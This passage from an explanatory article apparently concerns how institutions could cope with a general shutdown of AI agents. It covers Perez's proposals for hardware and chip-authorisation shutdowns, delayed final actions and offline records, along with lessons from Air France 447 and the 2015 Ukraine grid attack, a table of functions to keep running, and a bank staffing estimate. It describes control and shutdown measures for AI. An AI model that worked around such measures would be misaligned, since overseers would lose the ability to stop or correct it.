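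Shutting down the hardware could partly solve the problem of competing developers. Several companies' models may run in the same data centres, so one order to the owner could stop them together, though cutting the electricity to a data centre would also stop ordinary software running there. No law Perez surveyed covers the chips or the power supply. He also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation, so nobody would have to order a shutdown. But whoever renewed the authorisations would have much the same control as the owner of a single provider.

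His second proposal covers cases where stopping fails or interrupts something essential. Besides the legal duty to keep a minimum service going, he wants agent-controlled physical equipment to have a marked manual control that anyone nearby can use. Some actions should become final only after a delay, so that a person can still cancel a large transfer or recover a deleted file. Institutions should keep offline copies of essential records where no agent can change them, and practise restoring them.

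Perez argues for these measures from law and history and doesn't test how well they would work. One of his own examples is discouraging. In February 2026, people at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

### How well manual procedures work elsewhere

Airline pilots let computers do most of the flying, but they also train to fly by hand. Failures can still be disastrous when people have to take over suddenly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators pointed out that the two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

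Hospitals keep paper forms in case their record systems fail. A general shutdown of AI should be easier for them to handle than such a failure, as long as their records, telephones and laboratory systems work without AI.

The most encouraging case is from Ukraine. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the crews knew how to use them.

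### What to keep outside AI

A general shutdown needn't include every program that uses machine learning. An order against advanced agents could leave older, specialised software running, such as the tools that mark polyps. For the work that does stop, the table gives only a rough judgement of what is realistic, because nobody has ever tried a general shutdown.

| Function | What to keep | Is it realistic? |
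|---|---|---|
| Water and electricity | Hand-operated controls and crews who practise with them | Yes, where the equipment still allows it |
| Payments | Fixed software rules and staff who can approve urgent transfers | Yes, with more delays and perhaps more fraud |
| Emergency medicine | Written rules for ranking patients, paper charts and staff trained without AI | Yes, for urgent cases |
| Lending | Officers who can decide a file alone | For a fraction of the files |
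| Software | Programmers who understand the most important code | For urgent repairs, but doubtful for large programs that AI wrote |
| Defence against AI-assisted hacking | Simpler systems, offline records and people who can disconnect networks | Only partly, if attackers still have their models |

The bank only needs enough staff to review its most urgent loan files by hand. If it receives 400 files a day and an officer can review eight a day without AI, reviewing them all would take 50 officers, but reviewing the most urgent quarter would take 13. If each of the 13 practiced working without AI for one day a month, that would take 13 working days a month, less than one full-time job. The larger cost is employing 13 people who can do this work when the bank needs fewer while the agent is running.

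The European Society for Organ Transplantation suggests periodic "AI-off" practice in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. A longer trial would show more than a one-day trial, in which staff can postpone difficult work until the AI returns. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which office workers went without language models for four days and kept diaries. A bank could run a similar trial with one lending team for a month and compare that team's decisions with those of the teams that kept the agent.

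Hacking is the hardest case because a shutdown could take models away from defenders while criminals and foreign governments kept their own copies. A government might exempt a few models for defence, but it would have to trust them just after judging similar models too dangerous to run.
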